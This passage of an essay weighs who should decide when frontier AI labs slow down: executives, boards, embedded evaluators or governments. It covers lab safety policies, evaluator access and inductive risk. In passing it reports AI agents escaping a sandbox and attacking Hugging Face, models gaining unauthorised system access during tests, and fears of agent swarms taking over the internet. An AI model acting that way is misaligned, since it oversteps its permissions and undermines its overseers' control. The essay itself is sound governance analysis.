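People who work in "policy" also have different loyalties. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy staff helped vet research papers, and that this affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may block. At Google, according to Fox Business' source, risk assessments came to focus on danger to the business instead of danger to users after compliance staff absorbed the responsible innovation team. Giving policy staff a veto would protect the public only if their job were to protect the public.

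### Rules that a company can rewrite

Ulysses' plan worked because his crew kept him tied up when he begged to be released, but a company that writes its own rules can usually release itself from them. Google's fairness score fell when a competitor appeared. OpenAI opposed erotica until Altman changed his mind and announced the new policy in a post. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in its 2026 revision. Each company had less to lose by changing its rule than by keeping it.

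Some of these changes may have been wise, since a rule written before anyone had seen the technology can easily be wrong. A lab could still correct its mistakes without being free to loosen a rule to rescue a particular launch. It could, for example, apply any relaxed threshold only to models whose training has not yet begun, and publish the old and new wording with the name of whoever approved the change. Executives facing a deadline would then gain nothing from rewriting the rule, because the model they wanted to release would still have to meet the old one.

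## The case for leaving the decision to executives

Executives would object to a rule that nobody at the company could change, because following it might sometimes do more harm than breaking it. Someone has to weigh a model's danger against its benefits, the money the company would lose by waiting, and what rivals would do in the meantime, and executives see that as their job.

### What a delay costs

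In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains the harm of delay partly through the death of his father, from a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, slowing the whole field by a year would lead to many preventable deaths, which would not appear in a model's test results. Holding back one model for a month would do far less harm, since medicines take years to develop.

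In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) says that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. A tester will record the same skill as a dangerous ability, but an executive has to consider that withholding the model from attackers also withholds it from defenders.

Money matters to this argument because it pays for computing and research, including safety research. Amodei also believes that a successful company can make its rivals more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up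 the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this is a bad trade-off if even the best current safety practice is "woefully inadequate".

### One person who answers for the decision

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single decision-maker in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), defending one president over an executive council. Sharing the office among several people, he wrote, "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The political theorist Dennis Thompson later called this the problem of many hands.

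If a committee approves a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital, the tester can say the scores were within the limits, the lawyer can say the rules allowed the release, and the head of security can say both colleagues seemed satisfied. When one executive makes the decision, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June fit Thompson's description, since several groups each saw part of the problem and none was accountable for all of it.

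But naming one person achieves little unless outsiders know what that person decided and somebody can penalize them for it. OpenAI, for example, has not named whoever cleared Astra for release. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out, and a board that can't do without its chief executive has little power over him.

### Who pays for caution

Executives also argue that an expert with a veto has too little reason to use it sparingly. Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 100 and carry a 1 percent chance of harm worth 5,000. The expected harm is 50, so the release is worthwhile. But an expert who would take the blame for the harm and get no credit for the benefits is safer saying no, and would be even if the risk were a tenth as large.

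The same reasoning works against executives. If the chance of harm rises to 4 percent, the expected harm is 200 and the company should wait. But a company that receives 30 of the benefit and would pay for only a tenth of the harm still expects to gain 10 by releasing the model. Delay can also cost experts money. Researchers at the labs often hold shares, so the argument that experts escape this cost applies better to outside advisers, such as the psychologists on OpenAI's wellbeing council.

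### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

The argument from competition has changed a lab's rules more than any other. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering deployment as well as development. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

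Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that promise. Anthropic now argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

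The lab replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments refer to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic committed to in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
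| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

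Anthropic's commitment to delay is weakest in a close race (the last row), which is when it is most tempted to hurry. A close race is also the most likely case. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The second reason was that the US government had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. The third was that one company might be unable to provide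 the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". A statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, also mentioned "heightened competition".

Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but not a reason to go ahead, and Anthropic says it added the stronger safeguards whenever it was unsure. The political climate affects whether other companies will follow, not how dangerous a model is. The limits of what one company can do are a better argument, since nobody can keep a promise to do the impossible. But Anthropic could have kept its promise by not training the model.

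Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He credited the company for admitting this openly instead of changing the text just before a release. Anthropic has since revised the policy three more times, most recently in May.

Version 3.0 also limits executives' use of the competition argument, the one they most often give for deciding alone. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer justify going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, which is the most outside consent Anthropic requires for any argument.

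### The restriction of Claude Mythos

Two months after dropping its promise, Anthropic held back a model anyway. In April 2026 it revealed Claude Mythos Preview, which could find severe software flaws automatically, and said it did not plan a public release. *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, recounts that the company then set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model for defence. In June, Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

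The thresholds in version 3.0 covered biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking, so Anthropic's leaders seem to have restricted Mythos on their own judgment. They also found an option between release and refusal, which a reviewer with only a veto could not have ordered. The same freedom let them decide in June that the safer version was safe enough.

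### August 2026: two companies, two answers

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI reached different conclusions about slowing down within a few days of each other. In mid-August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. According to 新智元, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent of tasks drawn from Anthropic's own research, compared with 85 percent for its human researchers. AI had made research at Anthropic noticeably faster, though not twice as fast. The company said it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements and it saw early signs of acceleration.

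In the report, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, after security incidents involving its own models (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). It also disclosed that its filters against help with bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic still concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work.

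OpenAI and Anthropic were in different positions. OpenAI was responding to its agents' escape and to the Astra finding. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, but Axios reports that staff had accidentally given them internet access, so they had not technically escaped. Anthropic's decision depended on its safeguards working as described, and the gap in its bioweapon filters is a reason to doubt that they always do.

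METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly supports Anthropic's executives. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR, an outside reviewer with access to extensive private data, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Executives can be right that a model is safe enough but still apply their own rule too leniently.

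### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

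He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are far more informative, so extra time is now worth having. He proposed evaluators with employee-like access inside each lab, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. But he argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

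His rivals answered the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a technology investor and former official in the Trump administration, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate.

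Amodei partly met that challenge in his second essay, on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company would also voluntarily wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. He proposed that the law require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

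Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo the same day. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Sacks disagreed, writing that Amodei's proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that smaller developers could not. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after the first essay, the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House but Congress had passed no new law.

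The delay is evidence that a chief executive will sometimes make a sacrifice, but Amodei may not have been the first person at Anthropic to want it. VandeHei and Allen describe earlier reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this account in his essay, so it is unclear how much of the caution began with him rather than his staff.

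### What executives stand to gain

Executives who weigh safety against money usually stand to gain or lose some of it themselves. Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. Karpf (2026) had made this criticism in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also argued that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of others.

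OpenAI postponed its share offering, and Altman told *Fortune* in September that the company had too much safety work to do to go public this year and could do it better as a private company. The delay may have had other causes, and outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced the decision. But Altman at least avoided having new shareholders judge every slowdown by its effect on the share price.

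Anthropic's investors disagree about Amodei's warnings. Some wanted him to tone them down, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, while another told Axios that the warnings were credible. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent on the morning it revealed its training delay, according to Reuters, as cited in Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders punish every delay.

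Computing contracts may create a steadier pressure. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion. Spread evenly, the commitments come to $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. He expected revenue to grow enough to cover the difference. Those figures are a year old, but a company with contracts on that scale needs new models to sell, and it has to keep paying for computing during a long slowdown.

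Executives can also influence the advice they receive. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic could veto or redact an outside review of its August report, according to that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto may affect what a reviewer writes, though. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises future reviewers more freedom to publish.

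### Deciding whether a review applies

An executive who controls whether a review happens has less need to influence its result. A 2023 dispute at OpenAI concerned this kind of control. At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed models before release, and OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of its main model.

Keach Hagey described the dispute in a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article adapted from the book *The Optimist*. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, included a screenshot of Altman's message in a document he sent to three directors shortly before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

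Sutskever was trying to persuade the directors to remove Altman, so he had reason to choose damaging examples. Altman may also have misunderstood a lawyer or spoken to a different one. OpenAI responded to the wider accusations in March 2024 with a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The published summary does not cover GPT-4 Turbo.

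Whatever Altman intended, the exchange shows a weakness in leaving such questions to executives. Murati heard the legal team's opinion from the person who wanted to release the model, and she would not have learned that the lawyer disagreed if she had not asked him. OpenAI now refers unclear cases about what its Preparedness Framework covers to the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy and also approves releases. Either company could require anyone who wants to skip a review to get the exemption in writing, directly from the person entitled to grant it, with a copy to the reviewers.

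## The case for boards, outside evaluators and governments

Even a written exemption from review would come from a company employee, whose pay or standing may depend on the launch. Supporters of outside control conclude that nobody in that position should make the final decision. A football referee usually plays worse than the players, but they accept the referee's decisions because the referee gains nothing from the result.

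### Control in *Who Can Say No?*

*Who Can Say No?*, an October paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, defines control as an "effective capacity" held by identifiable people. These people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt an action in time to change the outcome, and they must answer for failing to act. The power to warn, audit or recommend does not count as control. By this definition, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no control over a release, but the board's committee does if it learns of a problem in time.

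The paper puts three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. An organisation that has never tested its stop should admit it. OpenAI could cite the two delays that Kolter's committee requested, but it would also have to name whoever cleared Astra.

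Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs write a record before each important decision, showing who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker. Only an outside supervisor would learn who had objected, so a junior tester could object safely. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as classifying an incident as minor. On 27 June, the record would have named whoever advised letting the ExploitGym evaluation continue.

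The supervisor would lead a team inside the lab, with an employee's access and money from a fund that all the labs pay into. The team could stop three actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

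Labs would also publish how long they took to build each generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a lab finishes a model every three months and its reviewers need four months for each. After a year the lab has built four models and the reviewers have checked two. The paper calls unresolved findings "review debt". A long review can still be a poor one, so the two figures do not measure safety. The lab would therefore also publish in advance what the reviewers must complete before it takes the next step.

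Bank supervision is the model for this kind of oversight. Supervisors work inside a large bank but are paid by the state or through a levy on the industry. They can send a letter, issue an order and ultimately withdraw the bank's licence, and the bank takes the letter seriously because the stronger measures may follow. Supervision can still fail. The Swiss regulator FINMA had worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Bank supervisors also enforce a published ratio of capital to lending, and AI has no comparable number.

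The authors list fifty older mechanisms, from the devil's advocate to the stock exchange's automatic trading halt, but present them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a professional interest in the idea. The paper also concedes that a lab could withdraw from a contract if stopping became too costly, so the authors expect legislation to be necessary eventually.

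### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's legal power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The company's staff helped to reverse the decision. One of the four was Sutskever, and the other three were independent directors with no shares in OpenAI, as close to disinterested as any directors in the industry.

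More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and three of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Many signatories trusted Altman, but the crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. The directors weakened their position by saying very little about why they had fired Altman.

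This episode is poor evidence about slowdowns, because the directors had removed a chief executive and had not tried to delay a model. Staff might accept a month's wait for a release far more readily, and Kolter's committee says it met no resistance. The episode does show that a board's legal power is of little use if using it leaves the company unable to function. In this case the researchers, who could walk out, sided with the executive.

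The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The committee's newer right to approve releases should prevent a repeat, and Paul Christiano's appointment gives it a member who can question a technical report.

Christiano has also evaluated frontier models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is a senior adviser. The OpenAI Foundation says he will now recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI. OpenAI's board has gained his expertise while the government has lost his help with evaluations, which suggests that few people are qualified to do this work.

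### Evaluators inside the labs

Unlike directors, who meet at intervals, embedded evaluators work in the building. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to arrive too late, because they tested a finished model shortly before its release. They could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began during development with a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Testing a finished model also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal work.

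Anthropic began giving six METR staff employee-like access in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire taking part. The published terms differ considerably.

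| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | If it disagrees with the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff use them | Its own assessments; Anthropic may redact some categories but cannot block publication | It may say whether a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | It may explain how the limits affected its conclusions |
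| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected alignment tests, over six weeks | Results on released models only, with redactions | It may go to executives or to the board's safety committee |

The details of METR's terms at Anthropic come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to benefit the company's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

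None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most promising way for findings to affect a decision. Transluce gives its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can block a release. The committee therefore has a source of information besides the company, even about models that Transluce may not discuss in public.

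OpenAI keeps much control over that source. It approves the individual Transluce staff and decides on any request for more access, although Transluce takes no payment and can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, and Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but considers that promise unmet.

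Apollo's evaluators also cannot publish anything based on what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This rule protects readers from office gossip, but it could keep an ignored warning out of a report, since the evidence for such a warning is often an employee's account of a conversation.

Redactions have already limited what outsiders can learn about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the "narrow" categories in its October announcement, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe much of what was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could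 accelerate other developers, which is a reasonable aim for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Another weakness of outside evaluation is that the lab may be paying for it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen signed the company's misleading accounts.

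### The limits on METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR had already worked inside OpenAI once, after the Hugging Face breach. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report spending six days on OpenAI's premises. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen (Greenblatt, 2026). In their opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), they say they did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation, or its planned repairs.

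OpenAI presented the work as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour that had informed its own analysis. In its favour, the investigators took no payment and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. They published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They also corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked.

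Critics thought OpenAI was getting credit for openness on its own terms. One reader, commenting on a repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed the company for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access US air-crash investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants broader access in future, with outsiders leading or reviewing inquiries into the worst incidents, running the models involved and analysing their training data.

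Six days may have been reasonable for a quick report. The restricted scope is harder to defend, since an air-crash investigator would examine the control tower as well as the aircraft. The outsiders could examine only the agents' conduct, not the company's response, so the public account of why on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June still comes from OpenAI.

### Social ties and revocable access

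Evaluators who know enough to question a lab often come from the same circles as its staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would normally see a conflict of interest if an accountant had lived with or dated the people under audit.

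METR's record suggests that it judges Anthropic independently. It corrected Anthropic's count of the Opus 4.6 survey, and it thought the July models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't crossed. But each time it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without giving up a launch. Nobody yet knows what either organisation would do if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

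Replacing METR with people who have no ties to the labs would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would probably also weaken the reviews, because an outsider who has never trained a model may not know which records to request. Fixed terms, pooled funding and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at the lab would help reduce the conflict without excluding the people who understand the work.

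### What governments can do

A government can step in without a lab's invitation, but it has to know what happened there. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this duty did not cover the Hugging Face breach because the breach killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

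SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a superior about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

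The protection depends on a person's job, so a tester who measures hacking ability would qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not, even with the same information. The protection also does not stop a model while officials read the complaint.

Governments can sue after harm has occurred. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the breach was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came four months after the breach, but the prospect of damages can change later decisions. In the earlier example, a company gained 30 from a release with an expected harm of 200. If courts made the company pay for more than 15 percent of that harm, it would do better to wait.

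The government would need a new power to block a model beforehand, and Amodei's November proposals include one. That power might be narrow. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This puts the burden of proof on the side that wants to stop. OpenAI restricted Astra in August because it could not rule out a Critical capability. That finding would probably have failed in court, so officials with this power could have done less about Astra than OpenAI did voluntarily.

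## Is slowing down a technical judgment?

OpenAI and a court could reach different conclusions from the same Astra test results, because OpenAI asked whether it could rule out a danger and a court would ask whether anyone had proved one.

Test results alone can't settle whether an AI lab should slow down. If they could, researchers would have the best claim to decide. Whether a model can break into a hospital's network is a question of fact, but the lab must also decide how much risk it is willing to accept. Similarly, after inspectors measure a crack in a wing, the airline still has to decide whether the crack is small enough to fly with.

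### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument that such judgments involve values. He pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal dose of poison should demand more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

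Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". For any given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, compares hospitals with criminal courts. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so that it misses very few heart attacks, while a court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts very few innocent ones. An AI lab that treats every ambiguous result as dangerous will delay some harmless models, but if it waits for clear proof of danger, it will release some dangerous ones.

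In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how the amount of safety testing a regulator needs depends on how much worse they consider releasing an unsafe model than delaying a safe one. If they consider it 100 times worse, release makes sense only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. If the odds were even before testing, the tests must shift them by a factor of 100. To distinguish a model that responds harmfully to 1 in 100 test prompts from one that does so half as often, testers would then need 915 prompts without a single harmful response. A regulator who considered an unsafe release only ten times worse would need 458 for the same model and test.

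### Can experts just report the odds?

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, thought Rudner had given scientists the wrong job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) imagined a batch of polio vaccine that tests suggest is free of active virus. A doctor wants it for children, and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both the same probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each weigh the consequences.

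A lab's testers also serve people facing different decisions, such as whether to use a model inside the company, offer it to a few security firms, or sell it to everyone. A tester who reports only that the model is "safe" has to guess which use matters. Under Jeffrey's scheme, researchers would assign the probabilities but only advise on whether to slow down.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5 percent accepts the hypothesis that it is 0.5 percent, and so must still judge whether the evidence for that number is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept this hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Philosophers still disagree. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that Rudner's defenders, including Heather Douglas, have not refuted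 Jeffrey. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to another critic that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

The practical objection to Jeffrey is stronger. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that science advisers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the Safety Advisory Group has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even if the testers supply a careful range of probabilities, somebody has to turn it into a yes or no.

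Labs also publish too little for outsiders to decide for themselves, as Jeffrey intended. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has finished a model that is good at finding software flaws, and its safety team wants two more months to improve the filters. Let p be the probability of serious harm if the lab goes ahead now, and r the share of that risk that the delay would remove. L is the size of the loss, and D is the cost of the delay in the same units. Delay is worthwhile when:

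p × r × L > D

If p is 0.5 percent, r is 0.4 and L is 1,000, the benefit of waiting is 0.005 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 2. One executive counts only lost sales, puts D at 1 and wants to delay. Another also counts the hospitals that would go two months without a tool for repairing their software, puts D at 3 and wants to proceed. Both accept the same test results. Further testing would make them agree only if it moved p below 0.25 percent, where both would release the model, or above 0.75 percent, where both would wait.

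Suppose rivals will release similar models whatever this lab does. Attackers who can't get its model will often use another one, so the delay removes only a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1). The benefit falls to 0.5, and both executives proceed. The executives' argument from competition is about r, so a tester who responds by insisting that the model is dangerous doesn't answer it, because that is a claim about p. A law that held back every developer could raise r back to 0.4, and the two executives would disagree about D again.

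| Quantity | Who has a credible claim to estimate it | Main weakness of that claim |
|---|---|---|
| p, the probability of harm | Safety researchers, for what the model can do; security specialists, for who might misuse it | There may be no comparable cases to learn from |
| r, the share of risk a delay removes | Safety researchers, for whether more time would fix the fault; executives and governments, for what rivals would do | Executives who want to launch have a reason to put it low |
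| L, the loss | Policy specialists and experts in the particular harm, for its size; the people at risk, for how much it matters to them | The people at risk are rarely in the room |
| D, the cost of delay | Executives, for lost revenue; customers, for lost benefits | Executives who want to launch have a reason to put it high |

Researchers are best qualified to judge much of p and part of r. If they alone decide, they also set L and D, though their training gives them no special authority on either. An executive who decides alone has the opposite problem, and also controls the two quantities that most easily justify going ahead.

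### When p has no defensible number

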